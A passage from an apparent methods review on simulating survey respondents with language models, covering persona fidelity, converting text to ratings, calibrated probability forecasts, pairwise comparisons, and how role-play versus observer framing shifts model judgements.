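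A role-playing model has a default, the behaviour it would show without the profile, and this may persist even when the model is given a role. The most direct measurement of this default is in *ANIMASK*. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 short stories and drama scripts a little past the middle and had each of six models play all the main characters from there. At each of 3,846 decisions, they also recorded what the model did when the prompt kept the facts of the situation but left out the character's personality and goals. Another model sorted the actions into five levels of forcefulness, from yielding to crossing a line by force, threats or deception, and judged which levels suited the character.

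The characters acted within the suitable range at 80% to 86% of decisions, but this is weak evidence of faithful role-play because the model without the persona was already within the range at about three quarters of decisions. Depending on the model, the persona changed the action to a suitable one at only 7% to 18% of decisions. When the default action fell outside the range, the persona brought the action within it 54% to 68% of the time with five models and 36% of the time with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Defaults outside the range were more often too cautious for the character than too forceful.

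The simulated stories also stalled. In the originals, 39 of the 40 central conflicts were resolved, but only seven of the 240 simulated versions ended with a character achieving a goal. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but in all six models' versions she neither accepts nor refuses.

Because these are story characters, the comparison with the original endings is weak evidence about real people. Fiction writers resolve conflicts to end their stories, but many real people would put off a decision like the secretary's. Removing the persona is a better test because it compares the model's answers with and without it. A survey researcher can do the same by asking the same questions without the profile. If most of the answers stay the same, a high rate of plausible answers is no evidence that the profile affected the answers.

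Some of this caution probably comes from training chat models to be helpful and pleasant. Zhang and colleagues describe characters who kept their goals but accommodated one another. Their experiment did not vary the training, so it cannot confirm the cause. There is separate evidence that role-play makes models easier to persuade.

Evidence from questionnaires is less clear. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models agreed with statements that contradicted each other. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites a study in which models failed to show human-like response biases, including the tendency to agree. Both findings can be true if models agree with statements that people would not.

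### What the persona says and what it does

One of Zhang's characters, Isolde, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. In interviews during the story, she confirmed this every time and got full marks for staying in character, but when a decision called for force, she backed down, as the model did without her persona. Across all characters, those who described themselves more accurately did not act on their personas more often.

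Yang and colleagues studied the same problem with tests of the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). They measured a model's self-description with an ordinary personality questionnaire and its behaviour with 11 short situations. In each situation, the model had to choose a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explain the choice. GPT-5.4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for the relevant trait, and the researchers adjusted the scores to match the distribution among people. They had tested the situations on Chinese participants, up to 94 for each, and kept only the situations in which behaviour correlated with the person's own questionnaire score.

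The researchers then told 14 models to be high or low on each trait, with target scores of 4 for high and 2 for low. For 12 of the models, behaviour in the situations was further from the target than self-description in the questionnaire. DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed by an average of 0.12 points in the questionnaire and 0.55 in the situations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.31 and 0.54. Some of the 12 differences were tiny. GPT-4o, for example, missed by 0.48 in the questionnaire and 0.49 in the situations.

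Part of this gap is to be expected, because people show it too. Among the human participants, questionnaire scores correlated with behaviour at only 0.21 to 0.54, so someone who scores 4 for sociability will not usually act like a 4 in a particular situation. A model whose behaviour always matched its target score would be more consistent than a person. The questionnaire is also the easier test, because an instruction to be sociable nearly gives away the answer to a question about being sociable. Still, the result is a good reason not to accept a simulation of behaviour just because the simulated person describes themselves correctly.

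Yang and colleagues narrowed the gap between self-description and behaviour by having the model write down, before each decision, which traits it had, which of them the situation involved, and how to act consistently with them. The mean gap fell by 21%, and it shrank for 12 of the 13 models with complete results. On seven models, just reminding the model of its persona achieved about four fifths of the improvement. A smaller gap is not always more human, because people show a gap too. GPT-4o's fell from 0.55 to 0.39, below the human figure of 0.45.

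### Telling the model to be more human

If the default is too sensible or too cautious, an obvious remedy is to tell the model to behave more like a human. Pilli and Nallur tested three grades of this instruction:

- Level 1 gave only the role: "You are a participant in a research study."
- Level 2 called the model a human participant and asked it to answer "as naturally as you would in everyday life".
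- Level 3 told it to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases", naming framing, status quo bias and anchoring, and to lean towards intuitive and sometimes irrational judgments.

In the human data, 1,648 people each made one of six decisions after a simple or demanding conversation with the chatbot. Three decisions tested framing effects, in which describing the same choice differently changes what people choose. The other three tested the preference for whichever option is the status quo. The six decisions and two kinds of conversation gave 12 comparisons, and people showed a statistically significant bias in six of them.

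At levels 1 and 2, GPT-4.1 matched people in nine of the 12 comparisons on whether a bias was present. At level 3 it matched them in seven, because it now showed a bias in five of the six cases where people had not. Always predicting a bias would have matched six.

The table shows the size of the biases, which these counts leave out. It gives GPT-4.1's results after the simple conversation as Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two percentages that runs from 0 to about 3.14.

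| Decision | People | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: two risky plans | 0.21 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| Framing: distance to a restaurant | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| Framing: car or public transport | 0.23 | 2.22 | 2.09 | 0.35 |
| Status quo: dividing a budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Status quo: an investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| Status quo: a job offer | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

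Even with the plainest instruction, most of the biases were far too large. The model gave the same answer for almost every person, and a small change in the wording switched that answer for nearly all of them. Oddly, telling the model to be biased brought two of the framing effects much closer to the human size, but it also created a very large status quo bias in the investment decision, where people had almost none. Without the human results, a researcher could not have known which of these would happen.

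The effect of the instructions also depended on the model. GPT-5 matched people in 33% of comparisons at level 1, 42% at level 2 and 67% at level 3, the opposite of GPT-4.1's pattern. Both models are now old, and we can't tell from these results which instruction would suit a newer one.

A more basic problem with Level 3 is that the human participants did not receive its instruction. Using it therefore gives up the main advantage of role-play, which is that the model follows the same procedure as the participants. The instruction also names the effect the experiment is supposed to detect.

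Pilli and Nallur also checked whether the model had used what each person said. Including the earlier conversation raised GPT-4.1's accuracy in predicting individual choices from 47% to 63% on the transport decision and from 62% to 76% on the investment. But accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the person's replies with random text, so the model was mostly responding to the structure of the conversation rather than to what the person said.

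### Turning written reactions into ratings

Market researchers often want a rating from 1 to 5, and role-playing models are bad at giving one directly. Maier and colleagues found that simulated consumers nearly always answered 3 when asked how likely they were to buy a product, whereas most real consumers answered 4 or 5. The researchers' solution, semantic similarity rating, lets the model answer in words and works out the rating afterwards:

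1. The model, in role, writes a short reaction to the product.
2. A second model turns the reaction into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for five anchor statements, one written for each point on the scale.
3. A program calculates the cosine similarity between the reaction and each anchor, which is higher the more closely the two lists point in the same direction.
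4. The program subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and divides each result by their total. This gives a probability for each point on the scale.

In symbols, if s₁ to s₅ are the similarities and s_min is the lowest, the probability of rating r is:

p(r) = (s_r − s_min) / Σ_k (s_k − s_min)

Suppose a simulated consumer writes, "I'd probably try it if it costs about the same as my usual one." The similarities below are invented, but they are close together, as real ones would be.

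| Rating | Anchor statement | Similarity | Minus the lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I would never buy this. | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | I probably wouldn't buy this. | 0.62 | 0.02 | 8% |
| 3 | I might or might not buy this. | 0.65 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 4 | I would probably buy this. | 0.70 | 0.10 | 40% |
| 5 | I would definitely buy this. | 0.68 | 0.08 | 32% |

The differences add up to 0.25, so a rating of 4 gets 0.10 / 0.25, or 40%. The average rating is 3.96. Without the subtraction, every rating would get between 18% and 22%, and the average would be 3.07, however enthusiastic the consumer had been. The subtraction also always gives one rating a probability of exactly zero. Maier and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging the results from six sets of anchors.

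The probabilities describe how one piece of text compares with five others, not the chances that a real person would tick each box. Because the conversion spreads each reaction over several ratings, simulated consumers who all wrote the same thing would still produce a varied distribution. Some of the realistic-looking variety therefore comes from the conversion and not from differences between the consumers.

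The accuracy of semantic similarity rating depends heavily on how the anchors are worded. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested a variant of the method on texts whose correct rating was known. On 17 texts, replacing stiff anchors such as "I am very dissatisfied" with natural ones such as "Terrible. I was frustrated and angry the entire time" raised the share of exact matches from 53% to 82%. On a larger set of 69 texts, the method got about two thirds exactly right and 91% right to within one point. Accuracy ranged from 90% for texts about satisfaction to 33% for texts about importance. Asking a language model to rate the same texts directly was more accurate, with 87% exact matches for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 83% for GPT-4o. For Vera Pichardo, the advantage of semantic similarity rating is that the model that writes the reaction does not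 also grade it.

### The Colgate-Palmolive study

Maier and colleagues at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive tested the method on 57 surveys with 9,300 American participants in total. Each survey was about one idea for a personal care product. For every participant, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash play a consumer with the same demographics.

Their headline result is that the method "achieves 90% of human test–retest reliability". The 90% is a ratio of two average correlations, not the share of answers that were right. Nobody took a survey twice. To approximate repeating the surveys with new people, the researchers split each survey's participants into two random halves and calculated the average purchase intention in each half. They correlated the two halves' averages across the 57 products, then correlated one half's averages with those of an equally large simulated sample.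 After 2,000 random splits, they divided the mean human–simulation correlation by the mean human–human one, which gave 90%. The plain correlation between the human and simulated averages was 0.72.

The figure therefore compares how well the simulation reproduces which products people rate higher on average with how well another group of people does. A simulation can beat this human benchmark, as it can the test–retest ceiling for individuals, though the researchers describe the benchmark as a maximum. Both halves of a human survey contain sampling noise, and a good simulation can contain less. If the two halves correlated at 0.64, for example, a simulation that reproduced the true averages exactly would correlate with either half at 0.80 (the square root of 0.64) and score 125%.

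The table gives this score for three ways of getting a rating. In the middle row, the model that wrote the reaction also rated it. The second figure in each cell measures how similar the simulated distribution of ratings was to the human one, where 1 means identical.

| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 82%; 0.26 | 80%; 0.39 |
| Written reaction, rated by the model | 85%; 0.72 | 92%; 0.59 |
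| Semantic similarity rating | 90%; 0.88 | 91%; 0.80 |

The case for semantic similarity rating is strong for distributions but weak for ranking products. When GPT-4o read a text description of the product instead of seeing an image, direct ratings scored 90% for ranking and semantic similarity rating scored 83%. A company that only wants to know which ideas to drop could ask the model for a numerical rating directly.

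A simulation can closely match the distribution of human ratings and still rank products poorly. In a further test without any demographics, Gemini's distributions became closer to the human ones (0.91), but its ranking score fell from 92% to 50% with the best set of anchors and to 16% with the average of all six. Real consumers gave nearly every product an average close to 4, so a simulation that rated all products about equally favorably would match their ratings well but be useless for choosing between products.

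The researchers also adjusted the anchors by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that they don't know how well the method would work on others. When they wrote new anchors for a question about the product's relevance, the method's ranking score was 82%, compared with 91% when the model rated its own reactions. A fairer test would fix the anchors before anyone sees the human results.

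The study asked both people and models how likely they were to buy hypothetical products, and did not test actual purchases. People often fail to buy things they said they would, so a simulation that reproduced their stated intentions perfectly would often predict purchases they don't make. The study also did not test how much anyone would pay, which simulations get wrong in other ways.

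## Asking the model to predict, classify or compare people

A researcher who only wants to know what people will answer can skip the role-play and ask the model for an estimate. The estimate can be about one person, a group, or a choice between two people or two options.

### Predicting one person's answer

Here is an invented prompt for a single prediction, using the road charge from earlier:

> A 46-year-old nurse drives to work from a suburb. In an earlier survey she said fuel taxes are too high and buses are too rare. In her city, 40% of residents support a daily charge for driving into the centre and 60% oppose it. Which answer will she give? Reply with "support" or "oppose" only.

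The model outputs a single word, such as "oppose". The sentence about the city gives the base rate, or how common each answer is in the population. Without it, the model has to estimate both how popular the charge is and how this nurse differs from her neighbours.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) uses a prompt of this kind, with the person's demographics, their exact answers to one set of questions, a new set of questions on other subjects, and the share of the population that gave each answer. The model can match the population's totals by copying these shares, so accuracy for individuals is the more informative test.

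### Asking for a probability

The researcher can also fix the labels and ask for a probability for each. The last part of the prompt becomes:

> How likely is she to answer "support", "oppose" or "don't know"? Give three percentages that add up to 100.

The model might give a probability for each answer, such as "support 30%, oppose 62%, don't know 8%". This is more useful than the label "oppose", which would be the same whether the probability was 51% or 99%. Suppose a firm pays €1 to send a leaflet and earns €10 from each person who buys in response. It should send the leaflet to anyone with more than a 10% chance of doing so, but a model that returns only the most likely answer would label most of those people "won't buy".

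Probabilities also allow for people who don't fit their profile. The hardest voters to predict in the data that Ahnert and colleagues used included a strong Democrat in California who voted for Trump and a strong Republican in Texas who voted for Clinton. Any sensible label for these two people would be wrong, but a forecast that gives such a vote a 3% chance can be right if about 3% of similar people vote that way.

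Asking for probabilities instead of a forced choice reduces accuracy only slightly. Ahnert's team took the most probable option as the prediction for each person and scored it with macro F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. Their regressions estimated that the score was at most 0.03 lower than with a forced choice on any of the four surveys. Asking for probabilities also improved the predicted distributions within subgroups. Total variation distance was about seven percentage points lower for the American vote of 2016 and five points lower for the German vote of 2017, but only one point lower for the German vote of 2025.

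A model's uncertainty can also show where people disagree. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two of the authors and GPT-6 Luna judged the same pairs. The two authors agreed with each other on 69.6% of the pairs, and more often where the model was confident. Their rates of agreement were about what they would be if each person picked the model's favourite with the probability the model gave it. For example, two people who each pick the favourite 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²).

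All this depends on calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for every option instead of text. The models forecast how 100 Lithuanian employees would answer 68 questions about work, based on their profiles. Every model's forecasts were worse than a baseline that gave everyone the answer frequencies of 163 other employees. This was partly because the profiles had little predictive value, since a regression fitted to those 163 people improved on the frequencies by only 1%.

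### Why the likeliest answer removes variety

Giving each simulated person the answer the model rates most likely exaggerates small differences between groups. Suppose that 60 of 100 older residents and 40 of 100 younger ones support the road charge, and that the model correctly gives each older resident a 60% chance of support and each younger one a 40% chance. The simulation would then show all the older residents supporting the charge and none of the younger ones.

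| Use of the probabilities | Support, older | Support, younger | Individuals matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average them | 60% | 40% | – |
| Take the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Draw an answer at random | about 60% | about 40% | 52% |

Even when the model's estimates are perfect, taking the most likely answer for each person can turn a 20-point gap between groups into a 100-point gap. This is one way a simulation can exaggerate group differences, and counting correct answers would again hide the problem.

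Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė turned the same probabilities into answers in different ways. Their default was to round each person's average to the nearest point on the scale. This also loses variety, and it can produce an answer to which the model assigned a low probability. For example, equal chances of 1 and 5 become a 3. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human distribution was between 0.22 and 0.41 with rounding, depending on the model, and between 0.04 and 0.17 with random draws.

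Random draws can make a simulated person inconsistent, because the software draws each answer separately. A simulated employee can love the job on one question and hate it on the next. Drawing made the correlations between questions less like people's for all 14 models, and for seven of them the score for that pattern fell by more than half. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes the same trade-off with political parties. Drawing each answer according to its known share within the party left opinions on different subjects less than half as closely connected as people's. Making the simulated respondents' answers as consistent as people's pushed everyone in a party towards the same set of answers.

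The right choice therefore depends on the use. To estimate a group's percentage, the researcher should average the probabilities without converting them to answers. Random draws suit an artificial data set if nobody will study how the questions relate. When each person needs a definite label, the researcher has to choose a cut-off.

### Setting a cut-off from a base rate

The usual cut-off is 50%, which works badly if the model overestimates the chance of one answer. Suppose it gives ten residents these chances of supporting the charge: 92, 88, 85, 81, 77, 72, 66, 61, 48 and 35%. A 50% cut-off labels eight of them supporters. If a reliable poll has found 40% support, the researcher can instead rank the ten and label the top four as supporters, which puts the cut-off between 77% and 81%.

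This method uses the model's ranking of people but ignores how high its probabilities are overall. A researcher who still wants probabilities can correct them by dividing everyone's odds by the same number, chosen so that the average probability equals the base rate. Here that number is about 4.5, so a 92% chance (odds of 11.5) becomes 72% (odds of about 2.6), and a 35% chance becomes 11%.

The base rate must come from the same population and nearly the same question. A single cut-off also corrects the model's bias only if that bias is the same for everyone. If the model overstates support only among young people, too many of them will score above the cut-off, and correcting that requires a base rate for each age group. A cut-off doesn't restore variety either. In the example with 200 residents, overall support is 50%, so a cut-off that selects the top half would still label every older resident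 a supporter and every younger one an opponent.

After this adjustment, the simulated total is correct by construction, so it is not evidence that the simulation works. Testing the simulation requires checking whether the right people are above the cutoff.

### Learning from a person's own judgements

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to predict individual judgements. In the study, 32 professional annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies and decided which was more helpful or more harmless, or chose "neutral". The model received up to eight of an annotator's past judgements and predicted new ones in two steps. It first predicted whether the annotator would have a preference. If it predicted one, it was then given a separate prompt to predict which reply the annotator would prefer.

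The researchers also tested two additions to the examples: a log of the annotator's clicks and scrolling, and a spoken explanation the annotator gave while watching a replay of their own session. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and, where there were examples, over different numbers of them. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
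|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgements and click logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgements and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |

The best setting the researchers recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples, reached 58.1% and 55.8%. Making a judgement took just under a minute, but explaining it took about five more. Most of the benefit came from the first four examples.

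Some of the gain came from using the annotator's own examples, since results with other annotators' examples were 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. But the gain was small, and averaged over all settings, the method did not reliably beat always predicting each annotator's most frequent label. He and colleagues also examined cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority, which no prediction of the majority view can get right. The method predicted the annotator's answer correctly in 36% to 37% of these cases, only slightly more often than a random choice among three labels would.

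The design may have limited the method's performance. For the first step, the researchers chose examples balanced between "neutral" and a preference, so the model could not see how often the annotator actually chose "neutral". That rate was one of the few stable things about the annotators. Among the ten who did both tasks, the rate in one task correlated at 0.73 with the rate in the other. An easy next experiment would be to add each person's base rate to the prompt or use it to set a personal cut-off. All four models are also well behind current ones.

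### Estimating the share of a group

If the researcher only needs a percentage, the prompt can leave out individuals altogether:

> A survey asks nurses who live in the suburbs of a large city whether they support a daily charge for driving into the centre. What percentage will answer "support", "oppose" and "don't know"?

In a single response, the model predicts a whole distribution of answers, such as "support 31, oppose 57, don't know 12". *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested a range of behavioural tasks and confirmed Prolific's finding that this method tends to be more accurate than simulating people one by one. The main exceptions were models trained specifically on human behaviour, such as Centaur-70B, which ranked second when the researchers sampled individual answers and last when they asked for the distribution.

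The likely reason is that models repeat themselves when asked for single answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the two methods for choices among about 300 airports. When the model named one destination at a time, 300 times, its answers were concentrated on very few places. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between these answers and the distribution the model stated directly was 0.64, and raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 only reduced it to 0.61.

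The percentages should come from the model's written reply rather than from the probabilities it assigns internally to the options. *SimBench* (2025) found the written percentages far more accurate for every chat-type model it tested. *SimBench* prompts the model to "estimate what percentage of your group would choose each option", which addresses the model as a member of the group even though the task is to estimate the whole group's choices.

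A stated distribution contains no individuals, so it cannot show whether the nurses who oppose the charge also complain about the buses. Each new subgroup also needs another request. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* instead asks for a distribution for each simulated person and averages the results.

### Comparing two people or two options

The earlier example of comparative judgement set a nurse against a designer. A prompt that compares two options looks like this:

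> A 46-year-old nurse drives to work from a suburb. Which measure is she more likely to support? A: a daily charge of €5 for driving into the centre. B: closing two central streets to cars. Reply with "A" or "B" only.

The output is one letter, or a probability if the researcher asks for one. To turn many such choices into a scale, researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every person or option a score s. The probability that i wins against j depends only on the difference between their scores:

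P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Solving for the difference gives s_i − s_j = ln(P / (1 − P)). If the model picks A over B in 80% of comparisons, the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so A scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than B. If the model also picks B over C 80% of the time, A scores about 2.77 higher than C, and the model should pick A over C in 94% of comparisons. A program finds the scores that best fit all the observed choices, so it can compare people who never appeared in the same prompt.

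The main attraction is that a general lean towards yes or no disappears. Suppose the model overstates everyone's support by the same amount b. For someone with a score of −1, the true chance of support is 27%, but if b is 2, the model will give 73%. In a comparison the error is on both sides and cancels:

(s_i + b) − (s_j + b) = s_i − s_j

Comparing people, like using a cut-off, corrects for the model's bias only if that bias is the same for everyone. A stereotype about nurses would still distort a comparison between a nurse and someone else, because it raises or lowers the estimate for the nurse only.

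The subtraction also removes the true level. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) deals with this by fixing the scores so that they add up to zero, because adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. Scores of 1.39, 0 and −1.39 could belong to three supporters of the charge or to three opponents. Human data must therefore supply the level. If the researcher has a base rate, the people with the highest scores become the supporters. If some of the people have already answered the question, their answers can be used to fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities:

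P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + c × s)))

Here a sets the level and c sets the spread. The spread needs fitting too, because the size of the gaps reflects how consistently the model chooses, which may have little to do with how much people differ. For example, a model that always picks A over B would strictly place them infinitely far apart.

Asking for comparisons often works better than asking for ratings directly. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites research in which scores based on annotators' comparisons were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a model judge options such as films and wines on qualities like emotional depth. They consistently got better ratings from comparisons than from asking the model for one value per option.

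### Order effects and conflicting rankings

Models often favour a candidate because of its position in the pair, whether first or second. The standard remedy is to run each pair in both orders and average the results, which *Who can we trust?* (2026) does before fitting the Bradley–Terry model. If candidate A's chance of winning is 75% when it comes first and 55% when it comes second, the researcher records 65%. A model that always picks the first candidate averages 50% for every pair, which correctly shows that its choices contain no information about the candidates.

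Averaging does not help if the language model has no single ranking. It might pick A over B and B over C, but C over A. Random variation can explain some inconsistency, but only up to a limit. If the language model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, then under Bradley–Terry and similar statistical models, which assume one ranking plus noise, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time.

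In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether a single ranking could explain the choices of seven open models. The models compared jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers tried every pair in both orders and with four wordings. The inconsistencies in the models' choices were larger than one ranking could explain, and they remained when the wording and order were held fixed. For example, one model would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

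The researchers instead propose a mixture of rankings, in which the model behaves as though it picked one of several rankings at random for each comparison and followed it with some noise. The mixture usually predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral and isotope tasks. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, however, it reduced to essentially one ranking, so it is not the whole explanation. Extra rankings may also reflect confusion rather than competing values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in some of its rankings and 41st in another.

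People's choices in the moral task were better described by a mixture of rankings too. About 59% fitted a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, while 26% fitted one that protects doctors and executives at their expense. Asking a model which option "people" prefer and fitting one ranking to the answers would hide a split like this. Before reporting a ranking, it is worth counting the preference cycles and checking whether several rankings predict unseen pairs better than one.

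### Judges and examinees

Testing companies want to know how hard a new exam question is before anyone takes the exam. This means making a prediction about a group: the share of candidates who will get the question right. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) used models as both judges and examinees, with 667 questions from the USMLE, the American licensing exam for doctors, and 528 from the PANCE, the exam for physician assistants. As judges, the models rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 or picked the harder of two questions. As examinees, they answered the questions.

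The table gives the rank correlation with real difficulty for the best model in each row. Gemma 4 31B was the best judge throughout.

| Method | USMLE | PANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: direct rating | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Judge: 5 comparisons per question | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Judge: 40 comparisons per question | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Examinee: right or wrong | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Examinee: probability of the correct option | 0.33 | 0.39 |

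Forty comparisons per question beat direct ratings for all six judges on the USMLE and for five of the six on the PANCE. Part of this advantage may come from asking more often, since each question got one rating but at least 40 comparisons, each in both orders. With only five comparisons, the best judge's advantage was smaller on the USMLE and gone on the PANCE. The prompts also gave the model different roles. It was an experienced question writer for the ratings and an examinee judging what other examinees would find hard for the comparisons.

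Comparisons are practical because a sample of the pairs is enough. The researchers used 13,520 of the 222,111 possible pairs of the 667 USMLE questions. For most models, 10 to 15 comparisons per question gave about 95% of the accuracy reached with 40. More comparisons did not fix a model that judged pairs poorly. Gemma 3 27B gave the same verdict in both orders for 82% of PANCE pairs but was right only 53% of the time, so a model can pass the order check and still be inaccurate.

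Probabilities were again more useful than labels when models acted as examinees. The probability a model gave to the correct option predicted a question's difficulty better than whether the model answered correctly. The most capable models were not the most useful examinees, probably because it is hard to tell which questions people will fail from a model that answers nearly all of them correctly. Adding the examinee signals to the comparisons raised the correlation on unseen questions from 0.425 to 0.447 on the USMLE and from 0.450 to 0.480 on the PANCE, but gains this small could be due to chance. A single direct rating from Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, did about as well as the comparisons and examinee signals combined, with correlations of 0.443 and 0.488.

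### Predicting choices or generating them

A model can also produce artificial participants whose choices train a separate program to predict real people. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (2026), using a game in which a travel agent shows the player one of seven reviews of a hotel. The player decides whether to go, and gains by going to good hotels and avoiding bad ones. Over ten rounds, the player can learn whether the agent is honest. Six automated travel agents followed different strategies, such as always showing the best review.

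The researchers had language models play the game with short personas such as "Behave like an optimistic person", trained a small neural network on the choices, and tested it on 100 real players. With 4,096 players generated by Qwen-2 72B, the network predicted 79.1% of people's decisions correctly, more than the same network did when trained on 110 real players. A much simpler simulated player, which looked only at how positive the review was, gave 76.6%.

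Data from three of the five language models led to worse predictions than the simple rule about reviews. The useful models were the ones that responded to earlier rounds as people do, for example by distrusting an agent after a misleading review.

Shapira and colleagues also used Llama-3 8B, the weakest source of artificial players, to predict people's choices directly from the history of the game. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on data from the 110 real players and repeated both tests.

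| Llama-3 8B | Predicting people directly | Generating players to train the network |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 74.7% | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuned on 110 people | 79.6% | 80.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the model was better at predicting people's choices than at producing similar choices itself. Fine-tuning on a modest amount of human data improved both abilities and removed the difference between them. The data mattered more than model size, since the fine-tuned Llama beat a Qwen model nine times as large.

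Human data improved calibration as well as accuracy. Networks trained only on artificial players were badly calibrated, with predicted probabilities further from the real frequencies than those of a network trained on people. With the fine-tuned Llama's players, the average gap was 0.15. Adding the 110 real players to the training data left accuracy at 80.1% but cut the gap to 0.08. A firm would need that step if it sets cut-offs or weighs costs, but would not benefit from it if it needs only a yes or no for each customer.

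## What changes when only the task framing changes

In the hotel game, the unmodified Llama model was better at predicting people's choices than at making similar choices itself. But the two tests differed in more than the instruction, because one scored the model's own predictions and the other scored a network trained on its choices. A clean test would change only the task framing and keep the profile, question, answer format and scoring the same. Few published comparisons do this. In the closest ones, third-person prediction is modestly more accurate with many models, though not all. They also show that the framing can completely change how readily a model says yes.

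### Changing one's own mind, or predicting that someone else will

The cleanest comparison uses arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the reply that persuaded them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) draws on 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models judged each reply separately, once in each framing.

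In role-play, the prompt began "You are the Original Poster (OP)", gave the post and the reply, and asked whether the reply "has changed your view". In third-person prediction, the prompt described the model as "an impartial external observer" and asked it to predict whether the reply "has changed the OP's view". The prompts were otherwise nearly the same. Both defined a change of view the same way and asked for true or false, then a justification.

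All eight models judged fewer replies successful as observers than in role-play. They missed more of the replies that had changed the poster's view, but gave fewer false alarms (failed replies judged successful). In role-play, four models accepted too many replies, three rejected too many, and one made both errors equally often. As observers, all eight rejected too many.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers changed the most. It output "yes" for about 80% of the replies in the role of the poster and about 20% as an observer. The correct rate was 50%, the share of replies that had earned a delta.

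| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Role-play | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, as a share of all judgements | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| False alarms, as a share of all judgements | 37.6% | 8.6% |
| Total error | 45.6% | 46.8% |

A researcher using the simulation to estimate how many people an argument persuades would get 80% or 20%, depending on the prompt. The model made almost the same number of mistakes in both framings, but mostly of opposite kinds, so comparing only total error would miss this difference.

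### Separating a model's leaning from its ability

Total error depends both on how well the judge distinguishes replies that worked from those that didn't and on how readily the judge says yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements like these, separates the two. It assumes that each reply gives the judge some impression of how persuasive it is. Replies that worked make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge says yes when a reply's impression exceeds a cut-off.

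Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the judge's average impressions of the two groups, in standard deviations. A judge who can't tell the groups apart has a d′ of 0. The criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It is negative when the judge says yes readily and positive when the judge is reluctant to.

Both numbers are calculated from the hit rate, which is the share of successful replies that the judge says yes to, and the false-alarm rate, which is the same share for unsuccessful replies. Half of the replies were successful, so Gemini's misses in role-play, 8.0% of all judgements, were 16.0% of the successful replies, which gives a hit rate of 84.0%. Its false alarms, 37.6% of all judgements, give a false-alarm rate of 75.2%. As an observer, the model had a hit rate of 23.6% and a false-alarm rate of 17.2%.

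The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion of the curve below it. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 0.99. If the impressions in both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

| | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
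|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.31 | −0.84 |
| Observer | −0.72 | −0.95 | 0.23 | +0.83 |

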